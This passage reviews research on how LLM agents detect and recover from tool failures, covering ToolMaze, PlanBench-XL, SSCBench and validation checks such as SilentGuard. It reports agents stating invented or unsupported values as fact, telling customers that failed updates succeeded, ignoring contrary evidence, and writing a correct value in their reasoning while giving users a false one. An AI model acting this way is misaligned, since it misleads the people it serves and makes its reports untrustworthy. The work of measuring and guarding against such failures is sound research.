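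### When searches return nothing more often

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure plan-then-execute systems, argues more broadly for planning ahead, on the grounds that ReAct can keep repeating a failed call, while a planner can assess the failure against the whole plan and then switch tools or change later steps. The guide gives no measurements to support this. The argument also applies only if the planner learns about the failure, which ReWOO's original planner never does.

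*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) comes closest to testing the argument. It makes the tools less reliable, then compares an agent that writes a full plan with one that plans one step at a time. For questions about a structured knowledge base, the tools no longer corrected inexact identifiers. For a version of HotpotQA with several objectives per task, the search returned only its top match. Both changes produced empty results more often and forced the agents to re-plan more often.

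If immediate feedback made recovery easier, the step-by-step agent should have lost less accuracy. It had no consistent advantage. In many cases the drop was under 5 percentage points, and the two agents' losses were similar. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the step-by-step agent lost considerably more:

| Question set | Full plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GraphQ, a knowledge-base set | −7.8 points | −17.8 points |
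| HotpotQA, several objectives | −6.5 points | −19.0 points |

This supports Xu and colleagues' view better than their own test does, because the tools still worked some of the time and the agents had a chance to recover. However, it applies to full plans combined with re-planning, not to a placeholder plan that runs to the end unchanged. An empty result is also easy to detect. An agent that re-plans when a search returns nothing would have no such signal if the search returned `Sam Raimi`.

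## Fault-injection benchmarks: visible errors and plausible wrong values

Researchers use fault injection to measure how often models notice bad results. They deliberately corrupt a tool call or its result and observe what the agent does next.

Most of these experiments use step-by-step agents, which can repeat a call as soon as they see a bad result. A solver reads the results too late to repeat a call. If models miss bad results even when they can repeat the call, there is little reason to expect a solver to catch them.

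### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, generated 300 arithmetic problems and showed each to five models with a calculator's answer. They then corrupted the answers in three ways. If the correct answer was 25, the calculator might return 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (a flipped sign). The model read the problem and the result in a single prompt, much as ReWOO's solver does.

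| Model | Best score without calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

The models often copied the calculator's wrong number and made up a justification for it. The table somewhat overstates the damage, because the best scores without a calculator came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, usually with worked examples. But GPT-3.5 clearly accepted wrong answers to problems it could have solved itself.

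With step-by-step reasoning, a short warning that the tool can sometimes be wrong raised GPT-3.5's score on the corrupted problems from 46% to 81%. Worked examples without the warning raised it to 87%. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89% with the warning. Sun and colleagues also tried showing a confidence score or a checklist of likely errors, but neither was consistently better than the plain warning.

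In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, which was correct half the time. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, they judged between 62% and 92% of the answers correctly. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct answers. Errors that changed more characters were easier to spot, but their numerical size mattered less. Models also caught errors more often in problems they could solve unaided, although the larger models caught most errors even in problems they had got wrong.

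A wrong birth year is harder to catch in all these respects. `1959` differs from `1966` in only two digits, and a model cannot calculate a birth year as it can the product of two numbers. Sun and colleagues also tested unplanted errors from the object detector and action planner of a simulated household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at most 69 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

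### How ToolMaze injects faults

A calculator test involves one result and no later steps. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that places the fault inside a longer task. ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools modeled on real services for travel, finance, shopping and other uses. Language models combined these tools into 400 dependency graphs and wrote a user request to match each one. The agent receives the request and has to work out which tools to call and in what order. It doesn't write a placeholder plan, and it reads every result before its next call.

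Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four fault types.

| | Temporary (first call only) | Permanent (every call) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | "Tool Not Found" |
| Silent | Corrupted value, correct on a retry | Corrupted value every time |

A language model wrote ToolMaze's silent faults in advance. They include a price of −$50, a list of two items with a stated total of ten, and a record whose last update comes before its creation. Some return an irrelevant result, such as Tokyo's weather when the agent asked for Beijing's, which ToolMaze counts together with silent failures.

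The instructions for writing ToolMaze's silent faults required them to be "detectable by common sense or basic logic WITHOUT external verification". In the *Doctor Strange* plan, a passage about the film's lead actor would meet this requirement, but `Sam Raimi` would not. These are therefore among the easier silent faults to notice.

Zhu and colleagues report ordinary task success and two other measures. The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the agent responded validly to the fault, out of those in which it encountered the fault. Valid responses are retrying after a temporary fault, switching to another route, and stopping when no route is left. An agent can recover and still fail the task later for some other reason.

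Recovery cost measures wasted effort. For a run that met the fault, it is

$$1-\frac{c^*}{\max(c,\,c^*)}\,s$$

where *c* is the number of calls the agent made from the first bad result onward, *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and *s* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. An agent that makes five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.2, and a failed run has a cost of 1.

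The published averages are hard to compare between models because a run that never reaches the fault counts as 0. Under permanent silent faults, Qwen3.5-35B completed only 4.5% of tasks, yet its average cost was 68%. More than a quarter of its runs must have gone wrong before reaching the faulty tool, which made the model look more efficient than it was.

### Explicit and silent faults compared

When the prompt warned them about tool failures, the nine models recovered from 81.4% of temporary explicit faults but only about 28% of temporary silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.1% and about 18%. The average gap in recovery rates between explicit and silent faults was 37 points. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, partly because recovery from the explicit ones was low.

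Task success shows the same pattern. In each cell below, the arrow points from the score without the warning to the score with it.

| Model | No fault | Temporary explicit | Permanent explicit | Temporary silent | Permanent silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.75 → 27.75% | 6.0 → 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75 → 65.25% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.75 → 43.25% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
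| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75% | 68.0 → 71.25% | 34.75 → 46.75% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.75 → 19.75% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5 → 44.25% | 22.75 → 25.25% | 9.5 → 9.25% | 7.25 → 9.0% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell from 77.0% to 5.75% under temporary silent faults. It still completed 49.0% of tasks when the temporary faults were explicit. Calling the tool again would have fixed both kinds of fault, so most of the difference must come from failing to notice the silent ones.

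In a placeholder plan, software can handle some faults without involving a model. NVIDIA's automatic retries would clear every temporary explicit fault in ToolMaze, but they would not correct a wrong value such as a price of −$50.

### What the warning prompt changed

The warning tells the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data. It asks the agent to consider whether each result is coherent and usable, and to stop and report the problem if no available tool can complete a step. Zhu and colleagues combine success, recovery and cost into one score. The warning raised this score by 1 to 21 points, depending on the model, with the largest gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

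Part of that gain may come from the warning giving the agent permission to stop. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and gives no instructions for a step that cannot be done. ToolMaze counts stopping as success when a tool fails permanently and has no substitute. On these tasks, when faults were silent, Gemini's success rate rose from 5% to 54% with the warning. Gemini may have detected more faults with the warning, or it may have detected them without the warning too but continued.

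The warning may also make agents reject good results. ToolMaze's scores don't show whether it does, because Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with faults.

Advice about failures can also make an agent give up too early. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested agents on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. When an agent tried to finish with work undone, it received either a neutral reminder to take another turn or a list of the missing steps with an instruction to report any that remained blocked. The list lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.3 points relative to the reminder. In 20 matched pairs of runs, only the agent with the reminder succeeded. In all 20, the agent with the list stopped after hitting a temporary rate limit, even though it could have continued.

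### Alternative routes and model size

ToolMaze has 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity. The simplest tasks are linear chains of tools with no alternatives. At the second level, one step has an alternative, which may be a single tool or a short series of tools. The third level offers a choice between whole sequences of tools, and the fourth has several such choices in one task.

Agents did best at the second level, where tasks have one alternative route. Under permanent explicit faults and without the warning, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 5% of the linear tasks, 68% of those with one alternative, and 38% and 28% at the two higher levels. In a linear task, the agent has to work out that nothing will help and then stop, whereas one alternative gives it something straightforward to try. At the higher levels, it has more routes to search and more calls to get right, as the average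 task grows from about 5 calls at the lowest level to 11 at the highest.

An alternative route also helped when a simple retry would have been enough. Under temporary silent faults, DeepSeek succeeded on 1% of linear tasks and 27% of tasks with one alternative route. A placeholder plan that runs unchanged is like a linear task because it has only the route its planner wrote, even if the toolset offers others.

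Zhu and colleagues also asked whether larger models recover better. They fitted straight lines to the scores of six open-weight models against the logarithm of model size. For each tenfold increase in size, task success without faults rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points, so recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly.

Six models are too few to support such a precise ratio. They come from four developers, so differences in size are mixed up with differences in training. Without faults, Qwen3.5-397B completed 42.0% of the tasks and Qwen3.6-27B, about a fifteenth of its size, completed 42.25%. The recovery rate also averages over permanent and silent faults, on which most models scored very low. The fit gives some reason to doubt that increasing model size alone will solve the problem, but it can't predict how well a particular larger model will recover.

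### Less obvious errors

Two experiments from late 2026 use wrong results that are harder to spot than a negative price. Both test step-by-step agents.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as trading and travel booking, with simulated tools. It injected explicit errors and silent ones, which changed numbers in the tools' results by 20% to 60%, dropped items from lists or replaced single fields. The agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors and 58.8% of the silent ones as a problem. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs in which the call had succeeded, so 58.8% probably overstates how many silent errors they noticed.

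Kraishan then told one pair of models, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed faults about as often as before. This conflicts with *Tools Fail* and ToolMaze, where warnings helped. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction has less effect when the model is in the middle of a task, whereas the models in *Tools Fail* had only one result to judge. That doesn't explain ToolMaze, where the agents were also in the middle of tasks. A likelier explanation is that ToolMaze's faults are obvious to any model that looks for them.

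*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used real files and databases to measure how often an agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. This happened in 15.3% of runs where the system denied access to a file and in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

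An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. The instruction couldn't have helped in the revenue example, because the agent had correctly added up the rows it was given and invented nothing. A calculator in a placeholder plan would do the same.

Reasoning can reduce false answers, but more of it doesn't reliably help. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, the overall rate of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared reasoning and standard versions of models in three matched pairs and found that the reasoning versions' failure detection rate was 9.3 points lower. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often but didn't recover more often.

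### Newer models and more realistic faults

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, reran 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults, using a prompt that told agents to inspect unexpected results. Without further help, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Max together completed 10.9% of their runs. MiniMax M3, a later model than the one Zhu and colleagues tested, completed 5 of 80. Extended reasoning did not change the two DeepSeek models' combined total of 27 completed runs out of 160.

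Gupta tested stronger models with automatic recovery rules switched on. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable GitLab task whose outcome was recorded, which suggests that recent models can handle many explicit failures. However, the injected faults were mainly errors and lost responses, and the prompt supplied the exact text that the agents had to file, so the tests provide little evidence about how models handle plausible wrong values.

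The choice of faults has a large effect on the scores. When Panthi and Abdelfattah replaced ToolMaze's silent faults with ones modeled on production incidents, the two DeepSeek models completed about two thirds of the same 80 tasks, up from about 17% with the original faults. Completion overstates how many faults the models caught, since some runs passed with a corrupted value. ToolMaze's low success rates are not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark deliberately puts a fault in a field that later steps need.

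Its tools are also simpler than real ones. They look up fixed answers, so they can't reproduce a search index that gradually goes out of date or two services that share the same bad source. Zhu and colleagues leave cascading failures, in which one silent error sets off others, to future work. Their recovery rate measures how the agent responded to the fault. Checking whether the wrong value turns up in later calls requires other experiments.

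The software that runs the agents may also have lowered some scores. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which reuses ToolMaze to test a safeguard, reports that when a reply contained several tool calls, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation. The model could then continue as if all the calls had run.

Live services avoid some of these limits. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the MCP-Atlas benchmark runs on production servers, which return real rate limits and mismatched data formats. But those failures are mostly explicit. Silent failures on a live server are hard to count because nobody injected them and the researchers may not notice them.

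## Experiments that trace a wrong value to the final answer

Four experiments from 2026 trace a wrong value into later tool calls or the final answer, which ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, does not do. All four tested step-by-step agents, so a model could reject each bad result before continuing.

### Wrong values in later tool calls

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. A typical task gives the agent one identifier, such as a delivery attempt's ID, and asks for a detail of the related payment. The agent searches for tools by describing the information it has or needs, then calls them in sequence, using earlier results as inputs. Every task takes at least five calls, and a model cannot work out the stored values from general knowledge.

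To test recovery, Liu and colleagues blocked some of the tools that led to the answer, always leaving at least one working route. An agent that searched for a blocked tool found substitutes instead. In place of a tool that looks up a refund's status, for example, it could find these:

| Substitute | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Fails openly | `error: endpoint unavailable` |
| Fails silently | `tuna` as the refund status |
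| Does something else | The status of the order, as its description says |

Liu and colleagues then examined what four models did with the results. After a silent failure, the agents used the returned value as an input to a later call in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. After an explicit failure, no agent used the error message as an input. Tools that did something else made up at most 3% of the substitutes that any model called.

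In one run, GPT-5.4 encountered a tool failure that was signaled and one that wasn't while looking for the account number behind a purchase. The first tool returned an error message, so GPT-5.4 tried a similar tool, which returned `aaabbbundefined`. GPT-5.4 gave that as its final answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly reports that when models had to answer from unusable tool results, whether the tool signaled the failure accounted for almost all the variation in what they did.

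The 42.2% figure could be too low for ordinary errors, because the silent failures returned impossible values such as `tuna`. The figure counts attempts to pass a value on, because PlanBench-XL's software rejected any call whose input came from an unreliable tool. This meant a wrong value could not pass through a chain of working tools the way `Sam Raimi` does in the *Doctor Strange* plan.

Reusing a wrong value did not always lead to a wrong answer. In 80.6% of its failed runs with blocked tools, GPT-5.4 responded that it could not find or confirm the answer. The rejected calls may have helped by showing that something was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B more often gave a wrong value as the answer, in 65.9% and 71.7% of their failed runs, respectively.

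Blocking tools also made the tasks much harder. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of them with no tools blocked, about 30% when one route remained, and 11.4% when the only remaining route was the longest. The 11.4% figure is a poor measure of error propagation because the agent had to discover a longer series of tools as well as avoid bad results. A cleaner comparison keeps the blocked tools the same and changes only how their substitutes fail. There, silent failures gave the lowest accuracy for every model tested.

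Giving agents more time helped little. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues had the software send a message that the answer did not appear to be correct and that the agent should keep exploring. Most models gained less than 5 points, even with up to five such messages per task. A deployed agent could not rely on these messages, because the software needed the correct answer to determine when to send them. The agents' main difficulty seems to have been choosing among tools they had already found. In failed runs with blocked tools, an agent that made an unproductive call had already found a more useful tool 71.1% of the time.

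### One wrong argument in the first call

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) corrupted the input to a tool instead of its result. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. After a model wrote its first tool call, software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one and then ran the call. A weather request for London could become one for Manchester, or a date could move by 180 days. The tool worked correctly on the wrong input, as a search tool does when a wrong name in a placeholder produces the query `birth year of Sam Raimi`.

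Each model attempted the same task twice, once with the changed argument and once without it. The prompt and settings were otherwise identical. Pairing the runs in this way prevents differences in difficulty between tasks from distorting the comparison. The 1,085 pairs, from seven models, divide as follows:

| | Correct with the changed argument | Wrong with the changed argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without it** | 230 | 286 |
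| **Wrong without it** | 47 | 522 |

The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that the agents solved without the change, they failed 286 (55%) with it. In another 47 pairs, the agents failed without the change and succeeded with it, probably because of ordinary variation between runs. The net increase was 239 failures, or 22.0% of all pairs.

A changed argument can do harm only if the call runs, and many calls in this experiment did not. The prompt did not list the arguments each tool expected, so the software rejected many calls as malformed. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually wrote a final answer together with its tool call, and the software then ended the run without making the call. No tool ran in 165 of its 175 runs with a changed argument. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the change, so it could be mistaken for the most robust of the seven models.

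Gurram therefore looked separately at 376 pairs in which the run with the change made at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. In these pairs, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

Gurram calls this larger figure descriptive, not causal, because it includes only pairs selected by what happened after the change. If an agent noticed that it had received Manchester's weather and tried to repeat the request, but wrote a malformed call, that pair would drop out of the group. A pair in which the agent noticed nothing would stay in, so the selection could make the damage look worse than it was. The 22.0-point estimate avoids this problem because it includes every pair that Gurram could score, whatever the agent did after the change.

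### How Gurram scored the runs

Because the tools are simulated, one can work out what a correct run would have returned. Gurram wrote a program that checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments and made the right changes, such as booking an appointment. The program also checks whether the correct tool results support the values in the final answer.

Under this strict standard, declining to answer counts as an error, and so does reaching a correct answer without ever correcting the changed argument. Of the 286 runs that went wrong only when the argument was changed, 39 ended in a refusal and 48 left required steps undone. In 157, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument, and in 135 of those the final answer also contained values that the correct result did not support. These 135 runs are the clearest evidence of a wrong value reaching the answer,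 and they amount to about a quarter of the 516 tasks that the agents solved without the change.

Other scoring methods gave very different estimates for the same pairs:

| Scoring method | Error rate without the change | Error rate with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurram's program | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points |
| Majority of three language-model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 points |
| Matching words with a reference answer | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 points |

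The judges compared each answer with a stored reference that described the task but did not contain the answer. One reference read "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A judge with only that text cannot check whether a reported temperature is correct. The judges also marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even without the change, which left fewer correct answers that the change could make wrong. Word matching did even worse, because a report on the wrong city can share most of its words with the reference.

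Gurram developed the program's rules while looking at some of the same data, and the program agreed only moderately with three human annotators. However, the annotators had used the same uninformative references as the judges. When Gurram checked the 18 disagreements against the correct tool results, the results supported the program in 16 cases, supported the annotators in none, and were ambiguous in two.

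Earlier versions of Gurram's paper reported that an error propagated with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the older method could count a wrong answer as evidence of propagation even if the error hadn't caused that answer.

### How plausibility affects the answer

Gurram's changed arguments were all plausible, unlike PlanBench-XL's silent failures. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared plausible and implausible errors directly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. Fourteen models answered factual questions using web search results that software had rewritten to include a false answer. For a question about the current German chancellor, the false answer could be the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, an invented name, or the number 11.

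| False answer in the search results | How often it appeared in the final answer |
|---|---|
| Plausible, such as a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Invented name or implausible number | 36.9% |
| Unrelated, such as `11` | 12.6% |

Even on questions they could answer correctly without searching, the models gave the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain the errors. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated plausible false answers about half the time.

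Yang and colleagues also tested six models on 54 tasks in which the agent had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation, much as in the *Doctor Strange* plan. With correct tool results, average accuracy was above 98%. When they corrupted both the fact and the result of the calculation, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%, depending on whether the fact came from a search or from another language model. So the test doesn't show how much a wrong fact alone lowers accuracy.

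Some agents appeared to notice the conflict. They often made extra tool calls when the results were wrong, and some wrote the correct value in their reasoning but then gave the user the false one without a warning.

### When an agent has ignored contrary evidence

An agent that repeats a wrong value may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have received any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases in *SSCBench*. They argue that a fault-injection test shows that an agent ignored evidence only if the evidence reached the agent before it first relied on the wrong value, concerned the same item, and came from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result. The evidence must also be enough to refute the value, given what the agent already knows.

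Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the injected fault has prevented the change. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and looks up the reservation only afterward. Another makes the same false statement after looking up the reservation and seeing the old flight, so it has ignored evidence that the first agent had not yet seen.

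He and colleagues used four kinds of fault, with five models acting as customer-service agents in retail and airline tasks. Their main analysis gives these results:

| Injected fault | Runs in which the agent relied on the false information | Of these, runs with contrary evidence before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | 149 of 149 | 149 |
| Wrong type of payment method | 89 of 150 | 89 |
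| Wrong option for an ordered item | 47 of 58 | 15 |
| Update reported as successful but never made | 101 of 141 | 17 |

The return-date fault is the clearest case of agents ignoring evidence. The agents relied on the false return date every time, even though the result that contained it also included the outbound flight, and the two dates made an impossible round trip.

The results for failed updates need to be interpreted differently because, in 57 of the 101 runs in which the agent relied on the false report, it never saw the unchanged reservation. In another 27, it saw the reservation only after using the report. The overall rate of 72% correctly describes how often the false information spread, but in only 17 runs had the agent already seen the unchanged reservation when it relied on the report.

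Whether an agent sees the evidence against the false report depends largely on which agent it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in its 30 runs and relied on the false report in all of them. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report only once. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that led agents to look up the reservation, and agents then relied on the false report in 115 of 115 runs, up from 76. This suggests that getting an agent to check can matter as much as improving its judgment of what it finds.

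In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end. But a late correction does not undo a message or booking that depended on the report.

The same distinction applies to the web-search experiment. Yang and colleagues assigned one false answer to each question and rewrote the search results to match, so searching again would generally have returned the same false answer, and a model's own memory was often the only evidence against it.

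### What carries over to placeholder plans

None of these experiments ran a placeholder plan, so the following comparison is an inference from how such plans work. A fairly simple direct test would be to run the same plan twice, change one stored result in one of the runs, and compare both answers with the correct one.

The difference should be greatest for explicit failures. The step-by-step agents in PlanBench-XL never passed an error message to a later tool, and this was their most reliable defense. Plain substitution lacks that defense because it passes on every stored value, including error messages. This does not necessarily produce more wrong answers, because the error message can still reach the solver, and some software, such as NVIDIA's ReWOO agent, stops on a failed call by default.

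Substitution also passes on every silent failure, compared with 42.2% for the agents in PlanBench-XL. The remaining 57.8% does not measure how often a model caught the error, because those agents were exploring and could call a tool whose result they did not need. A planner, by contrast, usually includes a step because a later one depends on it.

Gurram's experiment is the closest match because it gives a working tool a wrong but valid input. A placeholder plan would probably do worse with such an input than Gurram's agents did. Gurram's scoring normally counted a run as correct only if the agent also made the call with the right argument, and a fixed plan cannot add that call. Gurram's agents also had a clue that something was wrong, because they could ask about London and receive a report on Manchester, whereas the solver in the `Sam Raimi` run has no such clue. The 22-point increase should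 not be applied to placeholder plans, because it comes from older models and from software that stopped many calls from running.

A step-by-step agent can decide during the run to look up a reservation, but a placeholder plan does so only if the planner included that step in advance. If the planner left it out, the solver has no more evidence than the agents in the 57 runs that never saw the reservation. If the step is included and the lookup works, the solver always receives the contrary evidence before writing its answer, whereas many of the step-by-step agents did not. The evidence could still arrive too late to stop other steps, such as sending a confirmation email.

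GPT-5.4's fall to 11.4% accuracy is the result that applies least to plan-then-execute agents. It reflects the difficulty of finding a long alternative route through hundreds of tools, and an agent following a fixed plan never looks for one.

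## Trials of validation checks between steps

In a placeholder plan, a validation check runs after a tool returns a result and before that result replaces the placeholder. In the *Doctor Strange* plan, software would check the result stored in `#E1` before inserting it into the query `birth year of #E1`. If the result failed, the software could retry the call, try another tool, attach a warning, or withhold the result from later steps.

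*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) puts the tests in the plan. Its planner writes a dependency graph in which each step comes with short Python tests of its output, or with criteria that a language model uses to judge that output. The plan therefore defines a good result in advance, which ReWOO's plans never do. The main trials of validation checks, however, used step-by-step agents, in which a model reads the checked result and can choose another call.

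Possible checks range from a glance at the error code to a second opinion from another model:

| Check | Example in the *Doctor Strange* plan | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error status | Did the search time out? | Any bad result with a success code |
| Type and schema (expected fields) | Is `#E2` a whole number? | Any wrong number |
| Value range | Is `#E2` between 1850 and 2016? | A plausible wrong year |
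| Condition written for the tool | Does the record name the film requested? | A wrong director in the right film's record |
| Extra query to the same tool | Does a list of Sam Raimi's films include this one? | A mistake that the tool makes in both replies |
| Second model as judge | Does the passage name a director? | A plausible wrong name |

A judge model can assess conditions that are hard to write as code. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026), a verifier model checks whether the result achieves the step's purpose, whether the tool's inputs match the request, whether the tool ran properly, and whether the call followed rules such as access permissions. If any check fails, the verifier sends feedback to the planner.

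### Conditions for individual tools

Writing conditions by hand for hundreds of tools is slow. Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors derive them from fault-free runs. For each tool, a program looks for regularities that hold in every recorded example, such as a field repeating part of the request, a number being positive, or one date preceding another. Processing 400 fault-free ToolMaze tasks took under two seconds and required no calls to a language model.

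On ToolMaze's harder tasks, these conditions flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of good results. An earlier version that checked only the schema flagged 55% of silent faults and 18% of good results. The newer catch rate of 79.6% is close to the 80% assumed in the earlier five-step calculation, and the false-alarm rate is far below the 5% and 10% considered there. False alarms still add up over many calls, and 14 of 114 fault-free runs had at least one.

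When a condition fails, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the failed condition and lists tools that could do the same job. Across four models, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the list of tools. In a separate test, a general warning alone did no better than no warning, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points. In a placeholder plan, no model reads the note in time, so the software would have to try the listed tools itself.

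The conditions did worse on faults modeled on production incidents, flagging about 46% of them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, they caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 errors in plausible text, the group to which `Sam Raimi` belongs.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. Results that fail are discarded, and only those that pass enter a store of trusted values, much like a checked set of `#E` variables. After a failure, the software tries the next suitable tool.

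Removing postconditions lowered GPT-5.2's average success on three groups of tasks with live tools from 57.0% to 46.2%, or about 13 tasks out of 118. Postconditions rejected 11.8% of calls, more than half because the result was empty. These results are good evidence that simple checks help with failures that weren't introduced deliberately, although Liu and colleagues don't report how many rejections were mistaken.

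One of the paper's own examples uses a postcondition that looks too strict. A user asks about the weather in New York, and a tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. The postcondition also requires humidity, so the software discards the reply and calls another tool, which returns the same weather with a humidity reading. The check added only one call, but without a second tool it would have stopped the run unnecessarily.

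### Public APIs that fail silently

Some wrong results pass every check on their form. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, by Sajib Acharjee Dip, Brian Ouyang and Lala Motlhabi, surveys how often this happens and then tests a safeguard called SilentGuard. The survey covered 15 public research APIs, which let software query services such as gene databases and catalogs of scientific papers. Dip and colleagues sent each API requests containing plausible mistakes, and 11 of the 15 failed silently on at least one request.

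The most common failure was ignoring a filter with a slightly wrong name. Ten APIs did this and returned a success code with the count for the unfiltered search. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Six of the 14 APIs that Dip and colleagues could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo.

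The survey shows how APIs handle such mistakes, but not how often agents make them. It also shows why a type or range check is of little use here, because 2,921,148 is a valid whole number. In Dip and colleagues' later tests, conditions mined by the Outcome Monitors method fired on 3.5% of runs with a wrong-count fault and on 6.2% of runs without one.

### Testing a count with extra queries

SilentGuard tests a count by asking the same API related questions. Suppose a catalog has 100 tumor samples, of which 70 have the status `pass`, 10 have `pass-provisional` and 20 have `fail`. The agent asks how many tumor samples have the status `pass`. The software then asks how many do not, and how many tumor samples there are in total. If the API applies its filters correctly,

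$$N(\text{tumor, pass}) + N(\text{tumor, not pass}) = N(\text{tumor})$$

The table shows a correct API and three faulty ones.

| Query | Correct API | Status filter ignored | Every count 1 too high | `pass` also matches `pass-provisional` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, `pass` | 70 | 100 | 71 | 80 |
| Tumor, not `pass` | 30 | 100 | 31 | 20 |
| All tumor samples | 100 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Result of check | Passes | Fails (200 ≠ 100) | Fails (102 ≠ 101) | Passes |

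In the last column, the count of 80 is wrong but the check passes, because the same API error affects both filtered queries. Detecting that error would require an independent source.

SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in a request, using two extra queries per condition. If a test fails, it sends the original request once more in case the fault was temporary. After a second failure, it removes the count from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. It then accepts only a count that has passed the test. If the agent keeps offering other counts, the software answers that the count cannot be determined.

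Conditions learned from examples can be wrong, so SilentGuard uses them to withhold a value only if their estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The estimate for a condition that held in *n* clean examples is 1/(*n* + 2), so a condition needs at least 98 clean examples to meet this limit. In the ToolMaze runs, no condition had more than 52 clean examples, and SilentGuard issued warnings but never withheld a value.

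### Warning the agent or withholding the value

In the main experiment, seven open-weight models acted as step-by-step agents and answered 36 questions, each about how many of a catalog's 400 records met two or three conditions. Dip and colleagues injected six kinds of fault that persisted however often the agent asked. The first three columns of figures are for runs with a fault.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | Declined to give a count | Correct when there was no fault |
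|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Value withheld (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

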